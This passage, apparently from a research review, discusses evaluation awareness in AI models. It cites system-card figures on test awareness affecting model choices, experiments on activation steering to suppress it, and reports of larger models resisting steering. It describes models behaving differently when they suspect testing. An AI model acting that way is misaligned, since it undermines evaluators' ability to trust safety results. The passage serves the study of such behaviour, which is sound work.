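The problem has grown since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, internal signs of test awareness seemed to affect a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount the safety results.

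#### Why this use may stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that testers should prepare for steering to fail on more capable models. The range of steering strengths that change a model's answer without damaging its abilities may shrink until no strength works.

Its evidence is a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The author subtracted the activation at "hawk" from the one at "owl" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, to get a vector meant to make the models call the bird an owl. The author then used five simple Python questions to measure the loss of ability. Smaller models gave the wrong answer about the bird fairly easily, but larger ones became incoherent first. Two more questions, tested on the three smallest models, showed a similar pattern.

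Larger models may also recover from steering, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes did in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Prompts designed to encourage recovery made it four times as common. The ability to detect and correct such disturbances is useful against attackers, but it can also undo a tester's steering.

The experiment is too simple to show that steering in general is close to failing. Its bird vector came from a single pair of words, and better vectors or steering at more layers might have worked. The author accepts much of this criticism in the comments and suggests that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague suspicion of being tested. One commenter, using a different way of editing the model, reports no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. Another argues that steering methods could become more sophisticated as models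 grow, and the author replies that success would then depend on continually finding better methods.

Petri 2.0, a testing tool that Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, uses more realistic scenarios to make tests harder to recognise. Testers can also run the same task with and without an explicit mention of testing, as peralice did. This comparison requires no access to activations, but it can't remove any suspicion the model has when nobody mentions a test.
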